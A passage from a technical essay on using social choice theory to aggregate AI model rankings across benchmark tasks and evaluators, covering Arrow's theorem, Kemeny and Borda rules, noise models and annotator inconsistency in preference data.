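2. If a group can impose X over Y when everyone else prefers Y to X, it is decisive on every pair. To see this for another pair V and W, let the group rank V X Y W. Let everyone else put V above X, Y above X and Y above W, with V and W in either order. Unanimity puts V above X and Y above W, and the group imposes X over Y, so V ends up above W. By independence, the outsiders' other preferences don't matter for V and W, so the group can always impose V over W. Pairs that include X or Y need a similar argument.
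3. Take any decisive group with more than one member and split it in two. Let the first part rank X Y Z, the second part Y Z X, and everyone outside the group Z X Y. The whole group prefers Y to Z, so the result has Y above Z. If it also has X above Z, the first part has imposed this against everyone else, and step 2 makes that part decisive. If it doesn't, then Y is above Z and Z is at least level with X, so Y is above X. Only the second part prefers Y to X, so the second part is decisive.
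4. Either way a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the split leaves a single decisive evaluator, who is a dictator.

Step 3 uses the same three rankings that produced the majority cycle among 39 evaluators. Pairwise majority voting meets all three of Arrow's properties, but because of such cycles it doesn't always return a ranking. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny always return one but violate independence.

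### Honest rankings

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved another theorem, about rules that accept every profile of strict rankings, always return exactly one winner, and can elect at least three different items. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, it cannot guarantee honesty, because some evaluator can sometimes get a preferred winner by submitting a false ranking.

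One dishonest evaluator can change the Borda result among the 55. If one of the twelve evaluators whose true ranking is B E D C A submits E B C A D instead, E rises to 135 points and D falls to 134, so E wins, which this evaluator prefers to D winning. An organiser can't require a rule to be fully protected against such manipulation, and can only ask how often it is possible and how much the manipulator needs to know.

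Benchmark tasks have no preferences to misreport, so the theorem applies more directly to human annotators and AI judges. The danger with tasks is that developers train on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses social choice theory to study how well leaderboards withstand rigging.

### Reinforcement against the majority winner

The most important conflict for choosing between Borda and Kemeny is between reinforcement and Condorcet consistency. When the output is a winner, no anonymous and neutral rule has both, as an example with nine tasks can show.

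| Tasks | Rankings of three models |
|---|---|
| Six coding tasks | two X Y Z, two Y Z X, two Z X Y |
| Three writing tasks | two Y X Z, one X Y Z |

The coding tasks are symmetrical, so a rule that treats tasks alike and models alike must declare a three-way tie. On the writing tasks Y beats both other models, so a Condorcet-consistent rule picks Y. Y is then the only winner the two groups share, so reinforcement requires it to win alone on all nine tasks. But on all nine, X beats both Y and Z by 5 to 4, so Condorcet consistency requires X, while Borda picks Y.

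Peyton Young showed in 1975 that, among anonymous and neutral rules that return winners, those that satisfy reinforcement and continuity are exactly the positional scoring rules, which include plurality, Borda and veto. Continuity means, roughly, that enough copies of one group can outvote any other group.

The conflict disappears when the output is a full ranking. Kemeny returns Y X Z on the writing tasks and a tie between X Y Z, Y Z X and Z X Y on the coding tasks. The two groups share no ranking, so Kemeny can return X Y Z for the merged group without violating reinforcement. When two groups do share a Kemeny ranking, merging keeps it. The total distance over all evaluators is the sum of the two groups' totals, so a ranking that minimises both totals also minimises the sum.

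Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny is the only neutral rule for rankings that has reinforcement and never places an item directly above one that a majority prefers to it. This second requirement is stronger than putting the Condorcet winner first. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, by Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, reports that Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the lowest Borda count, also puts a Condorcet winner first and has reinforcement for rankings. The paper also describes a later result by Young that Kemeny is the only anonymous, neutral and unanimous rule with reinforcement and *local* independence. Local independence means that removing the first or last item of the final ranking leaves the others in the same order. A leaderboard that uses Kemeny can therefore remove its top model without changing the order of the rest.

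Reinforcement for rankings does not guarantee consistent winners, though. With larger groups, Kemeny can put Y alone in first place on both the coding tasks and the writing tasks, yet put X first on the combined suite. An organiser who publishes only the winner, and whose readers will compare it with the winners on each half, therefore has a reason to prefer Borda.

The next table covers the main rules and two new ones. *Ranked pairs* accepts majority results from largest margin to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. *Maximal lotteries* returns probabilities instead of a ranking.

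| Rule | Monotonicity | Condorcet consistency | Reinforcement for winners | Reinforcement for rankings | Independence of clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant runoff | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
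| Maximal lotteries | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

Published tables of this kind can seem to contradict each other. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives Kemeny no mark for reinforcement because its table covers winners, while Boehmer and colleagues consider rankings. The two sources also differ on whether instant runoff is independent of clones. The table above follows Boehmer and colleagues, who cite a theorem that instant runoff is the only rule in its family of elimination rules with this property. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit, like Borda, can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first and is not independent of clones.

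### Voting-as-Evaluation

Lanctot and colleagues apply the axiomatic method to evaluating AI agents and call their approach Voting-as-Evaluation. They rank the agents separately on each task by score, so different tasks' scores don't need a common scale. The person running the evaluation then selects a rule by the properties it guarantees. The three properties that Lanctot and colleagues emphasise are Condorcet consistency, reinforcement for winners and independence of clones.

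Their opening example is a pentathlon in which three agents compete in five events. The ranking is A B C in one event, A C B in one, C A B in two and B C A in one. C beats each of the others in three of the five events, so an evaluator who insists on Condorcet consistency must name C. An evaluator who prefers reinforcement can use plurality or Borda, both of which tie A with C. Elo, a rating system based on the same logistic model as Bradley-Terry, also gives A and C equal ratings.

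They also use Elo to show how clones can distort ratings. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo estimates A's chance of beating C at only 63%.

They recommend maximal lotteries, which has all three of their properties. The rule finds a probability distribution over the items whose expected majority margin against any other distribution is at least zero. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1. In the 39-evaluator cycle, A gets 15/39, B gets 13/39 and C gets 11/39. The rule avoids the conflict in the nine-task example much as Kemeny does. Each model gets probability 1/3 on the coding tasks, while Y gets probability 1 on the writing tasks, so the two groups don't agree on a lottery and reinforcement doesn't apply.

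To turn the lottery into a leaderboard, the paper places every item with positive probability at the top, removes those items, and repeats the calculation on the rest. The reinforcement theorem applies to the lottery but doesn't automatically extend to this ranking. Maximal lotteries also fail monotonicity, since a model can lose probability by improving on a task. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists the same advantages of the rule but warns that adding a regularisation term, as some AI systems do, can change which axioms the rule satisfies.

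The choice of rule made very little difference to the ranking of eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games. All nine rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried put the agent Rainbow first, even though no two games ranked the agents in the same order. Only A3C moved relative to the others, ranging from second place under plurality to fifth under Borda and Copeland. On AgentBench, a suite of eight tasks for language models, every rule put GPT-4 first among 25 models. Both suites had a Condorcet winner strong enough that even rules not guaranteed to elect it did so.

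Their third data set was 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, between human players. They built rankings from about 90% of the games and used them to predict finishing orders in the rest. Copeland predicted best, and Borda did worse than Elo. Copeland has only one of the three properties the paper emphasises, and it was the only Condorcet-consistent rule in this test. None of the axioms is about prediction, so the result doesn't count against them, but an organiser who wants predictions can't use the table to pick the best rule.

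### Diversity and stability in benchmarks

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often a rule violates independence or how large the violations are. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with tasks as voters and measure these violations in 18 benchmarks. Eleven of the benchmarks rank models by mean win rate, a form of Borda, and the other seven by average score.

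Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings are unrelated. To measure sensitivity under mean win rate, they rank only the top fifth of the models and then search the other four-fifths for the set whose addition reorders those top models most. For averaged scores, they replace some of each task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order.

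More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Measured as the share of pairs that change order, sensitivity has a correlation with diversity of 0.96 for averaged scores and 0.61 for mean win rate. At the extremes, the OpenLLM leaderboard has a diversity of 0.82, and the worst noise found reverses 54% of its pairs, while SuperGLUE has a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its pairs reverse. In more than half of the mean-win-rate benchmarks, adding models could move at least one top model by half the length of the list or more.

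These are worst cases, found by searching for the most disruptive change, so ordinary additions to a leaderboard should have much smaller effects. The correlation of 0.96 for averaged scores is also less surprising than it looks, because adding random answers to a task is equivalent to lowering its weight, in this experiment to 1% of the original or less, and weights matter more when tasks disagree. The win-rate result is closer to Arrow's concern, but it covers only one rule. Pairwise majority would never swap two models because a third was added. Its weakness is that it can produce cycles, and whether those are common is an empirical question.

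### When real rankings avoid the impossibility

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible profile, and real benchmarks may never produce the troublesome ones. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, test this with metrics, such as accuracy and running time, as the evaluators. They use three conditions, each of which guarantees that pairwise majority returns a complete ranking without cycles and so meets all of Arrow's requirements:

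- *Single-peaked* rankings: the models can stand in a line such that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- *Group-separable* rankings: any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that each metric puts one whole group above the other, though metrics may differ on which group is better.
- *Distance-restricted* rankings, to degree 1: no two metrics disagree on more than one pair of models.

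The first two guarantees need an odd number of metrics, at least three. Duncan Black's 1948 argument explains why single-peakedness works. If we order the metrics by where their top-ranked models stand in the line, the middle metric's top-ranked model beats every other model. The middle metric and every metric to its left rank that model above any model further right, and together they form a majority. The same holds in the other direction. The rankings stay single-peaked when that model is removed, so repeating the argument fills second place, and so on down.

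Cycles occur in real data. On the Formal Logic questions of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, three models rank GPT-4 > Qwen1.5 > GPT-3.5 by accuracy, Qwen1.5 > GPT-3.5 > GPT-4 by running time, and GPT-3.5 > GPT-4 > Qwen1.5 by output length. Each model comes last once, whereas in single-peaked rankings only the two models at the ends of the line can come last. Gordienko and colleagues searched triples of models and metrics and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

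To see how often the conditions hold, they combined each of 83 sets of models with every choice of three or more of six metrics, giving 3,486 settings. Four metrics measure accuracy and two measure efficiency (running time and output length). The table gives the share of settings in which a condition held on all 57 subjects.

| Metrics in the setting | Settings | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Distance-restricted |
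|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 415 | 99.0% | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| At least one efficiency metric | 3,071 | 33.1% | 27.5% | 4.3% |
| All settings | 3,486 | 40.9% | 34.7% | 13.2% |

At least one condition held on every subject in 46.5% of settings. This test is strict because a setting fails if even one subject does. When subjects were considered individually, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same size.

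The top row of the table is the least informative because the four accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow. They produce nearly the same ranking, and most aggregation rules would return it. Choosing a rule is harder for a user who wants to trade accuracy against efficiency. With one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, single-peakedness held in 39.8% of individual cases, and majority gave a consistent ranking in 80.8%.

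The test probably makes the conditions look more useful than they are, for two reasons. First, at least 60 of the 83 model sets contain only three to five models. The paper's regressions show that the conditions hold less often in larger sets, so they should be less likely to hold for a leaderboard of fifty models. Second, 16 of the 42 metric sets have four or six members. With an even number of metrics, single-peakedness still rules out cycles of strict majorities, but ties between models can prevent a consistent ranking.

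However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning data sets, only 4 of 80 data sets met one of them, yet 40 gave a consistent majority ranking. The 55-evaluator profile also gives one, E D C B A, even though no line fits all its rankings. Only A and B ever come last, so they would have to be at the ends of the line. The ranking A D E C B would then require the line to have that same order, while B E D C A would require A C D E B.

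Gordienko and colleagues therefore suggest checking the majority results directly when the conditions fail. If there is no consistent ranking, the organiser can look for a Condorcet winner, which existed in 21 of the other 40 OpenML data sets. If there isn't one, the organiser can shortlist the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, then choose among them according to the organiser's priorities.

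### Choosing the list

Many reasonable lists of properties allow several rules. If an organiser asks for anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity and reinforcement for winners, plurality and Borda both qualify, but on the 55 rankings plurality elects A and Borda elects D. If the organiser replaces reinforcement with Condorcet consistency and independence of clones, ranked pairs qualifies, and so does the Schulze method, which compares items through chains of majority wins.

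A longer list of required properties can single out one rule, but most of the argument is then about which properties to include. Under Young's theorem, Kemeny is the rule for anyone who wants reinforcement and local independence. But Kemeny fails independence of clones, which may matter more for a leaderboard open to ten versions of the same model. Someone who already favours a rule can also look up a theorem that characterises it and present the axioms as the reason. Publishing the list in advance doesn't prevent this, though it does limit favouritism towards a model.

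The axioms also don't distinguish rare violations from frequent ones, because a rule fails an axiom if it violates it on even a single contrived profile. This is why measurements like those on MMLU are useful even to someone committed to choosing rules by axiom. The axioms also take the evaluators as given. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate axioms for the earlier step of cutting a large suite down to a few metrics. One of them requires the share of metrics that place a model in the top r to be nearly the same in the small set as in the full one, for every model and every r. Any positional scoring rule then gives similar scores on both sets, but the axiom doesn't settle which scoring rule to use.

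Some evaluators choose a rule without listing the properties it must have. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has language models rank one another's answers, then tries Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and other rules for combining those rankings. It adopts Kemeny because Kemeny's rankings agreed most closely and most consistently with those of human judges.

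## Choosing the rule most likely to recover a true ranking

Agreement with human judges is a good reason to adopt Kemeny only if the human judges are right. The statistical approach to choosing a rule similarly assumes that a correct ranking, the *ground truth*, exists and that each evaluator reports it with some errors. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast this with the view that evaluators have only their own preferences, so a vote can only find a good compromise between them.

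The organiser first chooses a *noise model*, which gives the probability of each ranking an evaluator might submit, for every possible true ranking. The model determines the rule, which returns the ranking that, if true, would make the whole profile most probable. This ranking is the maximum likelihood estimate. If all rankings were equally plausible beforehand, it is also the ranking most likely to be true.

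### Two noise models

The *Mallows model* makes a submitted ranking v less likely the further it is from the ground truth r:

P(v | r) = φ^d(v, r) / Z

Here d is the Kendall tau distance, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When φ is near 0, almost everyone reports the true ranking, and when φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely. The model is a version of one Condorcet proposed in 1785, in which a voter orders each pair of candidates correctly with probability p. If voters start again whenever their answers form a cycle, the result is a Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p. For example, φ = 0.8 corresponds to evaluators with p = 5/9.

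Kemeny is the maximum likelihood rule for this model. If n evaluators make independent errors, the probability of the profile is the product of their individual probabilities:

φ^D(r) / Zⁿ, where D(r) is the sum of the distances from r to the n submitted rankings.

Z is the same for every r, because renaming the items turns any ground truth into any other without changing the distances. Since φ is below 1, the most probable ranking is the one with the smallest total distance D(r), which is Kemeny's, and the organiser can find it without knowing the value of φ. Condorcet solved the problem only for two and three candidates, and Peyton Young found the general solution two centuries later.

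The *Plackett-Luce model* gives each item a positive strength π instead. An evaluator builds a ranking from the top down, as *Choosing to Rank* (2018) describes, and picks each next item with probability proportional to its strength among those that remain. The probability of the ranking X Y Z is therefore

π_X / (π_X + π_Y + π_Z) × π_Y / (π_Y + π_Z).

With two items, Plackett-Luce is the Bradley-Terry model. It is also a special case of the random utility models that Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia study in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012). In these models, each evaluator draws a noisy score for every item and ranks the items by those scores. Unlike Mallows, Plackett-Luce can represent two items that are nearly equal and a third that is far behind.

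The strengths that best fit the 55-evaluator profile, scaled to sum to 1, are about 0.32 for E, 0.30 for D, 0.19 for C, 0.14 for B and 0.06 for A. They give the same order as Kemeny's rule, E D C B A. The Bradley-Terry fit to the same rankings put D first because it breaks each ranking into ten pairwise comparisons and treats them as if they were independent.

### A margin of one disagreement

For the 55-evaluator profile, Kemeny's ranking (E D C B A) and Borda's (D E C B A) differ only in the order of D and E. Their total distances are 194 and 195, so under the Mallows model Kemeny's ranking is 1/φ times as likely as Borda's, which is only 1.25 times at φ = 0.8. One more evaluator's opinion on one pair would provide as much evidence.

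If all 120 orders were equally likely beforehand, E D C B A would now have a probability of about 54% and D E C B A about 43%, leaving 3% for the other 118. On these assumptions, C, B and A are nearly certain to rank third, fourth and fifth, but E is only slightly more likely than D to be best. A published Kemeny ranking doesn't show this difference in certainty. A smaller φ would favour E more strongly, but even the value that fits the profile best, about 0.69, makes E D C B A only 1.45 times as likely as D E C B A.

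The most likely ranking also may not start with the item most likely to be best, because many less likely rankings can share a different leader. If φ is above about 0.91, which corresponds to evaluators who get 52% of pairs right, D is more likely than E to be the best model, even though E D C B A is still the most likely ranking. With evaluators this unreliable, an item's chance of being best depends almost entirely on its Borda count. An organiser who needs only a winner could then do better with Borda than with Kemeny, even under the noise model that justifies Kemeny.

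Plurality's ranking has a total distance of 356, so under the model with φ = 0.8 it is about five quadrillion times less likely than Kemeny's. I would not take that number literally, because the Mallows model describes these evaluators badly. If E D C B A is the true ranking and φ = 0.8, the model predicts that fewer than one of the 55 evaluators will submit A D E C B, but eighteen did.

### Which rules a noise model can justify

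Conitzer and Sandholm started from a given rule and asked whether it is the maximum likelihood rule for any noise model. They require evaluators' errors to be independent and to follow the same distribution. Without independence, every rule would qualify, because a model could give probability zero to every profile on which the rule returns a wrong answer.

All positional scoring rules pass. For Borda with five items, Conitzer and Sandholm's model makes the probability of a submitted ranking proportional to

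5^s₁ × 4^s₂ × 3^s₃ × 2^s₄,

where s₁ is the number of Borda points the evaluator gives to the truly best item, s₂ the points for the second best, and so on. Multiplying over evaluators turns the exponents into Borda counts, so the profile is most likely when the item with the highest count is the true best, the item with the next highest is second, and so on down. On the 55-evaluator profile, this model makes D E C B A (5/4)² = 1.56 times as likely as E D C B A. The evidence about the top two is roughly as weak as under Mallows, but it favours D.

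Their model for plurality, in the version that identifies only a winner, assumes that an evaluator is twice as likely to put the best item first as to put it in any other particular position, and that all the other positions are equally likely. A has six more first places than B, so under these assumptions it is 64 times as likely to be the best of the five models. But the assumptions also imply that an evaluator who doesn't put the best item first is as likely to put it last as second. Few real evaluators can be like that, which is a reason to distrust plurality as a way of finding the truth. This objection doesn't depend on accepting Kemeny or any other rival rule.

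| Rule | Maximum likelihood rule for a winner? | For a ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, veto | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | No | Yes |
| Instant runoff | No | Only if the number of evaluators has a limit |
| Copeland | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | No | No |

The negative results come from reinforcement. If one ground truth makes both the coding tasks' rankings and the writing tasks' rankings most likely, it must also make the combined rankings most likely, because the combined likelihood is the product of the two. A rule that fails reinforcement therefore can't be a maximum likelihood rule. Conitzer and Sandholm use this argument to exclude Copeland and ranked pairs altogether, and instant runoff as a rule for winners. The same argument excludes Kemeny as a rule for winners.

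Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia (2009), in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, proved that a neutral rule that returns rankings is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model if and only if it scores whole rankings. Under such a rule, each submitted ranking v gives a score s(v, r) to every possible result r, and the result with the highest total wins. Given a noise model, taking log P(v | r) as the score yields such a rule, because logarithms turn products into sums. Conversely, given a score, setting P(v | r) proportional to 2 raised to the power s(v, r) yields a noise model, and neutrality makes the normalising constant the same for every r. Kemeny's score is the number of pairs on which v and r agree. Instant runoff is not a maximum likelihood estimator in this sense because each elimination must count infinitely more than the next, and ordinary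 scores can achieve this only up to some fixed number of evaluators.

This conflicts with the axiomatic method. An organiser who requires Condorcet consistency and independence of clones could adopt ranked pairs, but no model of independent errors would justify that choice. The conflict is less serious when errors are not independent, because the negative results then don't apply. For example, two AI judges trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes, and two coding tasks with the same flaw in their tests will often produce the same errors.

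A rule can also pass the test with an implausible noise model. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) suggests that when only a contrived model justifies a rule, it may be possible to modify the rule so that a better model justifies it. It also calls for rules that estimate the truth accurately even when a large group of voters colludes.

### Letting the data choose the noise model

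Since different noise models lead to different rules, the organiser still has to choose one. A common method, as Berker and colleagues note, is *cross-validation*:

1. Set aside some of the evaluators and fit each noise model to the rest.
2. Compute the probability that each fitted model gives to the rankings set aside.
3. Repeat until every evaluator has been set aside once.
4. Choose the model that gave these rankings the highest probability overall, and use its maximum likelihood rule.

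This is a rule-picking rule that chooses among the maximum likelihood rules of the models on the list. It can't select Copeland or ranked pairs, since neither is the maximum likelihood rule of any such model.

It can also go badly wrong, as adding a third model to Mallows and Plackett-Luce shows. In this flat-error model, an evaluator reports the true ranking with probability c and otherwise picks a wrong ranking at random. The model's maximum likelihood rule returns the most frequently submitted ranking, provided c is high enough that the true ranking is more likely than any single wrong one. On the 55-evaluator profile, that ranking is A D E C B.

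| Noise model | Most likely ranking | Average probability given to a held-out ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-error | A D E C B | 2.1% |
| Plackett-Luce | E D C B A | At most 1.4% |
| Mallows | E D C B A | At most 1.1% |

The averages are geometric means, computed by setting aside one evaluator at a time. The last two figures are upper limits because they come from models fitted to all 55 rankings by maximum likelihood, which can't do better on held-out evaluators than on the data used to fit them. Guessing at random among the 120 orders would score 0.8%.

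Cross-validation therefore selects the flat-error model and puts A first, although 37 of the 55 evaluators rank A last. The flat-error model wins because it accounts for eighteen identical rankings, which are extremely improbable under the other two models. Real profiles rarely contain so many identical rankings, but the problem is general. Cross-validation measures how well a model predicts what evaluators will submit, and evaluators can be predictable without being right. If they all share a bias towards longer answers, for example, every model on the list will learn the bias without distinguishing it from quality.

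The rule most likely to recover the true ranking can depend on how judges' errors are distributed. In *Rank Aggregation and Belief Revision Dynamics*, Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues (2017) simulated up to 100 judges who ranked four items and gave the true ranking 10% of the time. When every error was one adjacent swap away from the true ranking, the Borda count, which orders items by average rank, was the most accurate rule. Choosing the most frequent ranking almost never worked, because each of the three possible errors had a 30% chance of being given, compared with 10% for the true ranking. When errors were spread evenly over the 23 wrong rankings, choosing the most frequent ranking did best and Borda did worst. In a third version, where errors were less likely the further they were from the true ranking, Borda did at least as well as Kemeny.

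These simulations are a reason to prefer Borda to picking the most frequent ranking when judges know something about the subject, because such judges should make small errors more often than large ones. They are weaker evidence for choosing between Borda and Kemeny, because the differences were small and every judge was equally competent.

### Assuming less about the noise

Another response to the problem of choosing a noise model is to assume less. Bradley-Terry gives each item one number, and Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, show why this can fit badly. In their example, buyers compare four cars with fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. They always choose a car that gets at least 10 kilometres per litre more than the other, and otherwise mostly choose the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2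 in 6 comparisons out of 8, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 out of 8. Any one-number model then has to give car 1 a better chance against car 3 than car 2 has against car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 7 comparisons out of 8, while car 2 beats car 4 in all 8 because it gets 12 kilometres per litre more.

Instead of giving each item a single strength score, Shah and colleagues assume only *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that the items have an order such that, if i is above j, then i is at least as likely as j to beat any third item. Bradley-Terry satisfies this condition, as does every other model in which the probability of winning increases with the difference in strength. With one comparison for each pair of n items, the best achievable average squared error in the win probabilities is roughly proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. That is nearly the rate for models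 with one score per item, so in theory the weaker assumption loses little accuracy. In practice it loses more, because the method that achieves this rate has to search through all the orderings, and none of the faster methods they analysed matches it in every case.

The 55 evaluators violate even this condition if we take their proportions at face value, because E wins more often than D against B (33 times versus 29) but less often than D against C (36 versus 43). *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) proposes a model that drops the condition.

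One can also estimate the ranking without estimating all the win probabilities. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse the method of sorting items by how many comparisons they win. They call it the Copeland method, but it is a Borda count because it counts individual comparisons, not majority contests. They make no assumption about the win probabilities and prove that, up to constant factors, no other method needs a smaller gap between items to identify the top k correctly. This limit is no weaker for Bradley-Terry data. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) reports a similar result for methods that choose which pair to compare next.

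The constants matter, though. With 50 models and 100 comparisons for every pair, the guarantee holds only if the kth and (k + 1)th models differ by at least 22 percentage points in their average chance of winning. The matching impossibility result applies only to gaps of about 0.4 points, and the theorem doesn't cover the gaps in between.

The more important limitation is that Shah and Wainwright define the correct ranking as the order of the items' average chances of winning, which is the order a Borda count would give with unlimited data. Under strong stochastic transitivity, this agrees with the underlying order. Without it, the theorem shows only that Borda is a good way to estimate the ranking Borda itself would give with unlimited data. Someone who thinks a Condorcet winner should come first would reject that ranking as the target, however many comparisons were collected.

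### Whether disagreement is error

An organiser can test which noise model works if the task has checkable answers. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) scores rules derived from several noise models on three sets of questions with known answers, about animals, textures and languages. A rule that allows some voters to be more reliable than others clearly beat simple approval voting on animals and languages, but not on textures. Since the best rule can differ even between similar tasks, it is worth testing the candidate rules on a sample of the questions at hand.

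No such test exists for a question of taste, such as which of two poems is better. It also isn't always possible to tell from a profile whether its evaluators disagree through error or through taste. If 60% of the comparisons between responses X and Y favour X, every annotator might slightly prefer X and answer inconsistently, or 60% of them might always prefer X and the rest always prefer Y. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons can't identify conflicting groups, however many there are.

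Full rankings carry more information. Mallows and Plackett-Luce both assume a single central ranking, but *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) found that a model with several centres fits real data from settings such as racing and ranked-choice elections much better. If a profile has several centres, however, maximum likelihood no longer identifies one of them as the truth. The centres could reflect camps with different values or groups that make different mistakes.

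Asking the same person twice helps to separate these cases. In the example with X and Y, annotators who all lean slightly towards X would change their answer 48% of the time, while annotators with firm but opposing views never would. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in two data sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for very similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

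The paper argues that some of these annotators have no settled view to report, which is neither error about a truth nor a difference of values. It distinguishes four kinds of response:

- *Non-attitudes*, where the annotator has no preference but has to answer. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- *Constructed preferences*, which the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and later 54.
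- *Measurement artefacts*, such as a misread response.
- *Genuine preferences*, which tend to be stable over time and across wordings.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave different scores to identical exchanges, labelling 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the cases include only ratings that moved by at least 15 points. The classification also relies on judgment about which content could support a real preference. Carelessness could explain some of the cases, although the paper reports that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

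*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides different evidence that some preferences are weak. When the experimenter secretly swapped participants' stated preferences between texts, participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This is weaker evidence than a changed answer, because people can miss a swap and still have had a reason for their original choice.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The unsettled answers were therefore not just random noise around a common view, which collecting more answers would average out. The verdict depends on which annotators are included, but this doesn't show that the filtered verdict is better. Some of the inconsistent annotators may really hold more permissive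 views, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the models trained on the data.

Consistency checks also don't detect when annotators interpret the same question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent and still disagree. Clearer instructions would fix the disagreement, whereas a noise model treats at least one of them as mistaken.

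The maximum likelihood argument is therefore strongest for questions such as which proof is correct, where the answer doesn't depend on the evaluators and someone can check a sample. It is much weaker for harmfulness or tone. If the 55 evaluators are reporting their tastes, E D C B A may still be a reasonable compromise, but the 54% has no meaning as a probability because there is no true ranking to match.

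## Choosing the rule that leaves people best off

If the 55 evaluators are reporting tastes, an organiser can ask which result would serve them best instead of which ranking is correct. To answer that, the organiser needs a *utility* for each evaluator and each possible result, a number that measures how good the result is for that evaluator. A result's total *welfare* is the sum of its utilities over all evaluators, and the best rule is the one whose output has the highest total welfare.

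### When someone supplies the utilities

The organiser can write down a function u that converts an evaluator's ranking and a result into a utility. Berker and colleagues call a picker *welfare-maximising* if, for some u, it always returns the rule f in F with the largest total

Σᵢ u(σᵢ, f(σ)),

where σᵢ is evaluator i's ranking. They cite a 2011 paper by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia as an example of this approach, and prove that every such picker fails an axiom about shuffled rankings. The picker that minimises total Kendall tau distance belongs to the class, because u can be minus the distance.

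The choice of u can determine which rule is selected. Suppose the evaluators care only about which model comes first, and each values a win for their favourite at 1 and a win for their last choice at 0. The table shows five ways to set the values in between, and which rule each one selects from plurality, the two runoff rules, Borda and Copeland.

| Value of a win for the 1st to 5th choice | Most welfare | Next best | Rule selected |
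|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | A, 18 | B, 12 | Plurality |
| 1, ½, 0, 0, 0 | B, 19 | A and D, 18 | Top-two runoff |
| 1, ½, ½, ½, 0 | C, 32.5 | D, 32 | Instant runoff |
| 1, ¾, ½, ¼, 0 | D, 34 | E, 33.5 | Borda |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | E, 55 | D, 45 | Copeland |

Each of the five rules maximises welfare under some assumption, and none of the assumptions is absurd. The third assumption, for example, describes people who love their favourite, dread their last choice and don't mind which of the others wins. An organiser should therefore fix both u and the rule before seeing the rankings.

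The organisers of a 2024 competition at IJCAI, an AI conference, announced a welfare function in advance and scored entries partly by it. Berker and colleagues' entry, which picks rules by consistency and had not been tuned to the function, achieved 99.71% of the utility of a rival designed to maximise it. This suggests a rule can do well on a welfare function without being designed for it, although the result would be less impressive if a poor rule also came close to the rival's utility.

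### When only the rankings are known

Often nobody knows the utilities. Suppose 100 people choose between a and b, and each person's two utilities sum to 1. Fifty-one people value a at 0.51 and b at 0.49, and the other 49 value a at 0 and b at 1. The majority picks a, whose total welfare is 51 × 0.51 = 26.01. The total for b is 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 73.99, 2.84 times as much.

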